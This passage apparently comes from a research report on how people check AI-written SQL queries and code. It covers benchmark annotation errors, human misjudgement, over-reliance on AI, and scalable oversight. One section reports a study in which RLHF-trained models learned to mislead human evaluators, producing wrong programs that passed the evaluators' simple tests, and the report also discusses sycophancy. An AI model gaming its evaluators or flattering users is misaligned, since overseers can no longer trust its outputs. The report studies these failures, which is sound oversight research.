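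*TerzoN* relies on a person's judgement. It generates tests for TypeScript programs and displays the likely bugs most prominently. Participants, who were presumably programmers, exposed 72% more bugs with *TerzoN* than with an existing tool, fast-check, and accurately described more than twice as many. People can therefore help judge whether a program behaves correctly when a tool directs their attention well.

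*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes two mistakes that testers can make. A miss is believing that a program passed when it did something wrong, and a false alarm is believing that it failed when it behaved properly. The article calls it a myth that an oracle, the means of judging a program's behavior, simply tells you whether the program passed.

In an example from another DevelopSense article, a tester reports a problem and a program manager replies that it's a feature. They are using different oracles, and the article says that neither is wrong. The shop's accountant and its sales manager could disagree about order D in the same way, and studying the orders table longer wouldn't resolve it.

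### How often people approve wrong values

People also misjudge outputs even when the intended meaning is clear. Most of the evidence comes from research spreadsheets in which users tick values they think are right and cross out values they think are wrong. *End User Software Engineering*, a survey of research on people who program but aren't professional programmers, covers three such studies from 2005, including one by Phalgune and colleagues. Between 5% and 23% of the users' judgements were wrong. In all three studies, people were much more likely to approve a wrong value than to reject a right one.

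Even a few wrong judgements can hinder debugging for many people. *Six Challenges in Supporting End-User Debugging* (Ruthruff and Burnett, 2005) reports a study in which only 4.3% of judgements were wrong, but these affected how well 60% of participants searched for faults. In a later study, nearly 25% of judgements were wrong, and these affected the debugging efforts of 74% of participants.

Part of the reason is that the spreadsheet uses each tick or cross to identify suspicious formulas. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers* (Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel, 2005) describes one version in which it takes two ticks to cancel a cross. Suppose three wrong values come from the same faulty formula. If a user crosses out one but mistakenly ticks the other two, the ticks cancel the cross, leaving no basis for highlighting the formula. The study collected judgements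 from 20 students with no programming experience, and the paper describes the results as further evidence that such users make mistakes when testing.

The risk also grows with the number of values a person checks. Hofer and Wotawa (2015) calculate in *Fault localization in the light of faulty user input* that someone who misjudges 3% to 5% of values has a 26% to 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten judgements. At the survey's highest error rate, 23%, the chance would be 93% if the mistakes were independent. A non-expert who checks every step of a long query should therefore expect to misjudge some of them.

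Hofer and Wotawa warn researchers evaluating fault-locating tools never to assume that users have perfect knowledge. This warning also applies to the simulations of STEPS, TiCoder and Socrates, in which users never made a mistake.

The survey also reports two studies from 2000 and 2001 in which users became significantly more overconfident when they immediately saw the values a program computed but got no feedback about whether those values were correct. Displaying more intermediate results could therefore do harm if people take the presence of a value as a sign that it's right.

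Another lesson from the survey is that tools should give rejections more weight than approvals, since users' rejections are more often correct. Phalgune and colleagues tested a safeguard that stops many approvals from outweighing a few rejections, and it significantly improved the system's feedback. An AI assistant could do the same with the shop owner's remarks, treating "Order A is there twice" as a good reason to investigate and "looks fine" as weak evidence that the query is right.

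### The owner and the hired checker

The researchers in all of these studies could mark a judgement as wrong because someone had already decided the right value. Only the owner can decide that for the refund question. A hired checker sees the words "total sales" and perhaps a few rows of data, so he has to guess what she meant, however carefully he reads.

Like the checker, the students who used APEL hadn't written the questions themselves. They could report in a comment box that a question was ambiguous or confusing, but Zhong and colleagues didn't use these comments when they updated the probabilities of the candidate queries. A student who thought 200 and 180 were equally defensible would still have had to pick an answer, and APEL would have treated that choice as evidence about which query was right. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a future version could use the comments.

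Hiring more checkers reduces careless mistakes but doesn't reveal what the owner meant. If nine out of ten checkers choose 200, most people probably understand "total sales" as sales before refunds. That makes 200 a reasonable default, but the owner may agree with the tenth checker. A checker might, however, notice an ambiguity that the owner overlooks because her own reading seems obvious to her.

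User studies often clarify the intended meaning in advance. Ipeirotis and Zheng gave participants a hint with every task, for example that "most orders" meant the largest count of order numbers, and they describe the tasks as heavily disambiguated. People who ask their own questions at work don't get such hints, so they face errors from ambiguity that the study mostly excluded.

### Errors in the experts' answer keys

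People who know SQL run into the same limit when they write answer keys for text-to-SQL benchmarks. An entry in such a benchmark pairs a question with a query that is supposed to answer it. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* reports an audit of two widely used collections, in which researchers at the University of Illinois found errors in 263 of 498 entries in BIRD Mini-Dev (53%) and 76 of 121 in Spider 2.0-Snow (63%). Some entries had more than one kind of error:

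| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the wording | 77 | 37 | The question excludes the end points of a range, but the query includes them |
| The query misunderstands the data | 152 | 44 | An event has several budget rows, but the query doesn't add them up |
| The query relies on wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 | The query counts kindergarten pupils in grades 1 to 12 |
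| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables |

Most of the experts' errors don't depend on an unclear meaning. The most common kind is a misunderstanding of the data, which people can often find by running parts of the query. In four of the Spider entries, for instance, an operation such as a join repeated rows, much as the shop's first query repeated order A. Unclear meaning still accounts for a meaningful share of the errors, since about 15% of all the entries in each collection were ambiguous.

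Ordinary questions are probably ambiguous more often than that. The Spider 2.0 team used AI to reword its questions for clarity before publishing them. The auditors also counted a question as ambiguous only if its reasonable readings returned different results on the benchmark's data, or if it left the form of the answer unclear. For example, "What were total sales?" wouldn't count as ambiguous in a month without refunds, because sales before and after refunds would be the same.

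One BIRD entry asks which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest time on the third lap. The original query sorts the times as text, so 11:00 counts as faster than 2:00. This didn't affect the answer on the original data, but when the auditors added a made-up driver with a time of 11:00.365, the query returned the wrong driver.

The question was also unclear about which race it meant, because the database covers the French Grand Prix in several years. Adding another driver couldn't resolve that. The auditors clarified the question by rewriting it to cover every year, but whoever wrote the original may have meant a single race.

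These errors had remained after several rounds of expert review. BIRD's creators used double-blind annotation followed by an expert review. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of validation and another 5% in a second. Experts at Arcwise had earlier audited BIRD Mini-Dev and found 161 faulty entries, and the Illinois researchers confirmed those and found 102 more.

The new audit's judgments are also open to dispute, since the auditors sometimes had to choose a meaning themselves. In some medical questions, BIRD calculates a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. A patient born in December 1980 would be 40 in June 2020 by this formula, but 39 by the usual count of completed years. The auditors treat the formula as an error, citing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but a researcher who needed only approximate ages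 might have accepted it.

Errors in the answer key also distort the scores of AI systems. The Illinois researchers corrected 48 entries in a sample of 100 from BIRD's larger development set and retested 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. Five of its answers had been marked wrong because the annotators forgot to remove duplicates before counting. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, lost credit for two answers that had matched the original key because the system and the annotators had made the same mistake.

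### Asking what the person meant

The direct solution is for the AI to ask what the user means, but it first has to notice that the question is ambiguous. The Illinois researchers built an agent, SAR-Agent, that tries to detect ambiguity when it checks a benchmark entry. It runs a small query to test one aspect of the expert's answer and uses the result to decide what to test next. It then reports whether that answer is correct and whether the question is ambiguous. The researchers reviewed the entries that SAR-Agent flagged as wrong or ambiguous, and confirmed 83% of them in BIRD Mini-Dev and 89% in Spider 2.0-Snow. A similar agent could warn the shop owner about refunds before giving her a total, although at that accuracy some of its warnings would be unnecessary.

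Ipeirotis and Zheng describe two older systems that already ask users questions. DialSQL offers alternatives such as "sales amount" or "number of sales", and MISP asks users to confirm a column or condition that the model has predicted. MISP did badly in Ning and colleagues' comparison, where the dialogue often introduced new errors and quickly frustrated people. The kind of question may be partly to blame, since a shop owner may not know whether the AI has picked the right column but can say whether refunded orders should count.

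In simulations, a few good questions made the results much more accurate. APEL gained 19 percentage points of accuracy from an average of 1.8 questions per query, and most of TiCoder's gain came from the first answer. But the simulated users always knew the right answer, so the simulations don't measure what happens when a question reveals that the user hasn't decided what they want. Kumar and colleagues tested real spreadsheet users with Plan Mode, which asks clarifying questions first, but the finished workbooks were similar with and without it.

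"Total sales" could include or exclude refunds, tax, delivery charges, gift cards and unpaid orders. Those five choices make 32 possible readings, and the owner would find it tiresome to answer five questions to settle them all. An AI could instead run all 32 versions of the query and compare the totals. If the shop had no tax, delivery charges, gift cards or unpaid orders this month, every version would return either 200 or 180, and the AI would need to ask only about refunds. The other four choices would still be unsettled, so a saved query could return the wrong total in the first month that the shop sells a gift card.

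Even a single question takes time to answer. Suppose one owner in ten wants refunds subtracted, and the AI would otherwise include refunded orders for everybody. If the question takes ten seconds to answer, asking all ten owners takes 100 seconds for each wrong total it prevents. That is worthwhile if the figure is for a tax return, but annoying if the owner is just curious.

When little depends on the answer, the AI could state its assumption instead of asking: "Total sales were 200, including a refunded order for 20." The owner can object if she wanted 180, and otherwise doesn't have to reply. But she may overlook the note, so making her choose is safer when the figure matters.

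## Is a person's check still useful when the AI is better at the task?

Only the owner can say whether refunded orders count as sales, but an AI could do much of the rest of the check. It can count rows, look for repeated orders and trace a wrong total to a join, perhaps all better than a person can. GPT-5.4 repaired the broken queries from Sullivan and colleagues' study in 90–100% of attempts, while the study's participants got 24 of 37 completed tasks right. Given this gap, a person who checks the AI's work may add nothing, or may make the results worse by overruling correct answers.

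Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising work that the supervisor couldn't have produced. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setting as a weaker but trusted judge overseeing a stronger model that isn't fully trusted. AI developers care about this because they train and evaluate models partly on people's judgements. If the judges can't tell good work from bad, training rewards work that only looks good.

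Code is a convenient test case because a person can run a program she couldn't have written and judge it by its outputs, and researchers can then check her judgment by running the program on many more inputs. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists APEL, which uses small example databases, among the methods for helping people oversee models.

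### When wrong queries become rare

Suppose a checker catches 60% of wrong queries and wrongly flags 10% of right ones. She checks 1,000 queries from an older model, which gets 300 wrong, and 1,000 from a newer model, which gets 50 wrong. (All of these numbers are made up.)

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong queries she flags | 180 | 30 |
| Right queries she flags | 70 | 95 |
| Share of her flags that are correct | 72% | 24% |
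| Wrong queries she misses | 120 | 20 |

If $p$ is the share of queries that are wrong, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{0.6p}{0.6p + 0.1(1-p)}$$

She is as skilled as before, but most of her flags are now false alarms because there are many more correct queries to flag by mistake. She still catches 30 of the 50 errors. If each flag takes five minutes to investigate, she spends about 7 minutes per error caught with the older model and 21 minutes with the newer one.

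The check does harm if nobody investigates the flagged queries. If she treated every flagged query as wrong, her verdicts on the newer model's queries would be right 88.5% of the time, compared with 95% for someone who accepted every query. For a checker with her error rates, accepting everything is more accurate once fewer than one query in seven is wrong.

An AI might also break a correct query while trying to fix it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that treat a request to reconsider as evidence that their first answer was wrong, and warns that an onlooker can't tell this apart from a genuine correction. Suppose the newer model fixed all 30 errors that the checker caught but broke a third of the 95 correct queries she flagged. She'd end up with 52 wrong queries instead of 50. It's probably safer for her to tell the AI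 what she saw, such as "order A is there twice", than to ask whether it's sure, because the AI can test a specific observation against the data.

The example also assumes that she stays equally alert when errors are rare, but people tend to become less alert. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments from 2021 in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The rarer the cancerous cells were, the larger the share of them students missed and the fewer false alarms they raised. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of those, even though the researchers had told them the proportion in advance. If checking queries works the same way, the checker's catch rate for the newer model might fall to 40% and her false flags to 4%. Her flags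 would then be right slightly more often (34%), but she'd miss 30 of the 50 errors.

More checkers wouldn't necessarily help. If three people each catch 60% of errors independently, a majority vote catches 65%, but if each catches only 40%, the vote catches 35%. Epping and colleagues found this reversal in the blood cell data, where majority votes missed more of the rare cancerous cells than individuals did. Feedback helped in their later field experiment. Of the images people labeled, 20% were cancerous, and people missed fewer of these when half of the feedback images were cancerous. Similarly, a company could give staff who check queries extra practice on queries it knows are wrong.

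### How people use an AI's answer

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people recruited online four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants first answered alone. They then questioned an old OpenAI chatbot that they knew was usually right, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the chatbot alone scored 75%.

Each participant had exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers tested it beforehand. Participants got 72 of these 192 questions right, 40 of them by drawing out contradictions or piecing together useful facts, so questioning an AI can expose its errors even when the questioner doesn't know the subject. However, the overall accuracy implies that participants also answered wrongly about 100 times when the model's answer was right. Like the checker with the newer model, they therefore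 did worse overall than the model would have done alone.

That result isn't unusual. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. The combination typically fell short when the AI was better at the task and did well when the person was better.

What people see while checking can change how much they defer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The raters came from an online pool and weren't selected for skill at fact-checking. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences and individual raters about 75.1%. The researchers then took the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident and varied how much of its work raters could see:

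| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong. The AI's verdict made people follow it whether it was right or wrong. An intermediate result is more like a quotation than a verdict, so it's probably better for the shop owner to look at the joined table before she reads the AI's opinion of it. This is an inference from fact-checking. Even there, once raters had more practice, quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and a display with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help.

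Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a newer model, GPT-5-mini, with more than 420 non-expert online participants. On questions where the model was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the model was right and by 5 where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. This is weaker evidence of over-reliance than Jain and colleagues' result, because the suggestions didn't make people less accurate when the model was wrong.

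A long run of correct answers may make people defer to an AI much more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A shop owner whose AI has been right for months is in a similar position, though without the pressure of reading 50 images.

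Warnings may help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that a warning reduced how much non-experts picked up an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. But the marketers in Virk and Liu's study had a warning beside every analysis and still missed serious flaws.

### Training on people's approval

Training can make an AI's errors depend on who checks them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, developers build an automatic score that imitates those judgements, and training adjusts the model to score higher. The model can raise its score by doing better work or by making mistakes the judges don't notice.

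*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. In the programming part, ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged whether Python programs solved competition problems. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. A small model wrote some of the programs before RLHF and others after, and the students didn't know which were which.

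| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14 percentage points after the training, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. Evaluators spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests on the later programs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the extra approvals. Before the training, a wrong program typically failed the evaluator's first test, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to depend more on running them.

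The evaluators tried a few simple inputs and checked the outputs, which is all a non-expert can do. Training had made the programs good at exactly those inputs, which is a serious problem for anyone who judges programs by their outputs.

The programming result needs an important qualification because the model wasn't trained on actual human judgements. Wen and colleagues had too few of them, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this measure because evaluators in a pilot wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, all simple. It agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Still, it's not very surprising that this reward made the model good at passing easy tests. The question-answering part of the study is closer to ordinary practice, because the model was rewarded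 using a score trained on the preferences of real chatbot users. This raised the share of wrong answers that people approved from 46.7% to 70.2%.

The experiment is dated, since it used models with about seven billion parameters, which were already modest in 2024. Later evidence is mostly about a related fault, sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work that found sycophancy across models trained with RLHF, partly because the people who rate answers prefer agreeable ones. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, without measurements, that training on human feedback will leave AI-generated research with errors that reviewers are especially unlikely to catch.

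None of these works repeats the programming experiment with a current model. How well its result applies to current models probably depends on what developers reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness, it became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. A developer with thorough tests can therefore avoid much of the problem in competition programming. The problem is harder to avoid for a request like "What were total sales?", because no test covers what the owner meant.

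### Dividing a program into parts that people can check

Wen and colleagues' work on task decomposition used training to help the checker instead. Their system rewrites a program as a set of smaller functions, each with a described subtask, while keeping its behaviour the same. There are many ways to divide a program, so the researchers measured which ones helped:

1. They gave people differently divided versions of faulty programs to repair, and recorded how quickly the repaired program passed more tests.
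2. People wrote down what had helped or hindered them.
3. The researchers gave GPT-4 a few pairs of better and worse divisions as examples. GPT-4 then criticised a new division, revised it and picked the version that it predicted would help most.

The score for a division is the area under the curve of test results over time:

$$\eta(A_d) = \int_0^T \text{eval}(A_d^t)\,dt$$

Here $A_d^t$ is the program after a person has worked on it for time $t$, and eval is the share of tests it passes. A division scores well if people fix most of the program early.

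The study's 30 participants were all Python programmers. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from programming olympiads. The 19 "non-experts" could solve medium-difficulty interview problems, so they were far more skilled than the non-experts this report is about. All participants repaired programs written by GPT-4 that had failed at least one test.

| | Fully repaired without division | Fully repaired with learned division |
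|---|---|---|
| "Non-experts" | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

In one example, the system put two special cases of a problem into separate functions, and people quickly realised that a third was missing. This is encouraging because omissions are usually hard to notice. But every program was faulty and participants had to repair it, so the study doesn't measure how well people notice faults.

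The programmers clearly added accuracy here. When GPT-4 tried to repair its own programs, even with the learned divisions, its share of fully correct programs rose by only about 3 percentage points on one set of problems and 6 on the other. The programmers could help because they were better than GPT-4 at these problems, but they may not be better than current models.

People were also poor at judging which division of a program would help them more. When they compared two divisions without repairing the programs, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, while GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time.

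More recent results for dividing tasks are mixed. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split questions into about nine subtasks each and pass the subtasks it was unsure of to people. On the questions the model was least confident about, this raised accuracy by 25 percentage points for questions about long texts but lowered it by 42 points for graduate-level science questions. These samples are small, since the whole test set had only 122 questions across eight collections. Splitting didn't help with detecting deception. A conversation about gardening produced subtasks about gardening advice, but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. The shop's query could fail in the same way. An AI might split it into reading the orders table and adding up the amounts, and the owner could approve both steps without anyone mentioning refunds.

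### AI critics

A critic is a model that points out mistakes in another model's work. The best-known one for code is CriticGPT, which OpenAI researchers described in 2024. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), critics of this kind caught more bugs than unaided people and found errors in training data that reviewers had rated flawless. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a critic did so less often than the critic alone. Jain and colleagues add that these teams couldn't outperform the AI alone. People seem to have reduced false alarms without improving overall accuracy.

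*To Err Is Human* (2025) gives more recent figures for an AI checker, though this one checks published AI research papers instead of code. The checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%). In a separate test with 90 planted mistakes, it found 60%. People who review its reports can therefore discard about one in six, but they can find the mistakes it missed only by reading the papers themselves.

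The researchers and the checker also disagreed about which mistakes mattered. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker classed 76 as substantive and the researchers classed 86, but only 62 were in both groups. A person's judgement matters more here than in finding an arithmetic error, because how serious a mistake is depends on how someone wants to use the result. The same problem appeared in Vir and colleagues' tests, where AI models dismissed some planted faults as deliberate.

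A non-expert may be able to confirm a critic's report from the data, though not by reading the code. If the critic reports that the join repeats orders, she can ask to see one repeated order. If the critic can't produce one, the report may be a false alarm, or the fault may not have affected this month's data.

### Which queries should a person check?

If the AI is better on average, it makes sense to send people only the cases where it's likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and the majority vote of several raters for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when raters could see the quotations. Some of the improvement with quotations may come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again.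 In a later round, the combination reached 90.3% without any quotations. With or without quotations, adding raters improved on the AI's accuracy, although they checked only 15% of the sentences.

This works only if the AI's confidence reliably indicates when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues tried the same approach with GPT-5-mini and got 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. Their study was far too small to tell whether that 0.4-point difference was real. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor indicator of which questions those were. In detecting deception, its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance.

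Code has an advantage over these tasks because an AI can run a query several ways and compare the results. Disagreement between them may be a better warning of an error than the AI's stated confidence. However, *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that some bugs that depend on subject matter or complex meaning still need human intervention.

An AI's confidence is least useful when the intended meaning is unsettled. The shop's AI could be nearly certain, and right, that its query adds up the orders table correctly, yet return 200 when the owner wanted 180. A system that sent her only low-confidence queries would never show her this one. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate than any AI about their own preferences. The AI would therefore have to look for choices that only she can make, such as whether to subtract refunds, and show them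 to her however confident it is in the SQL.
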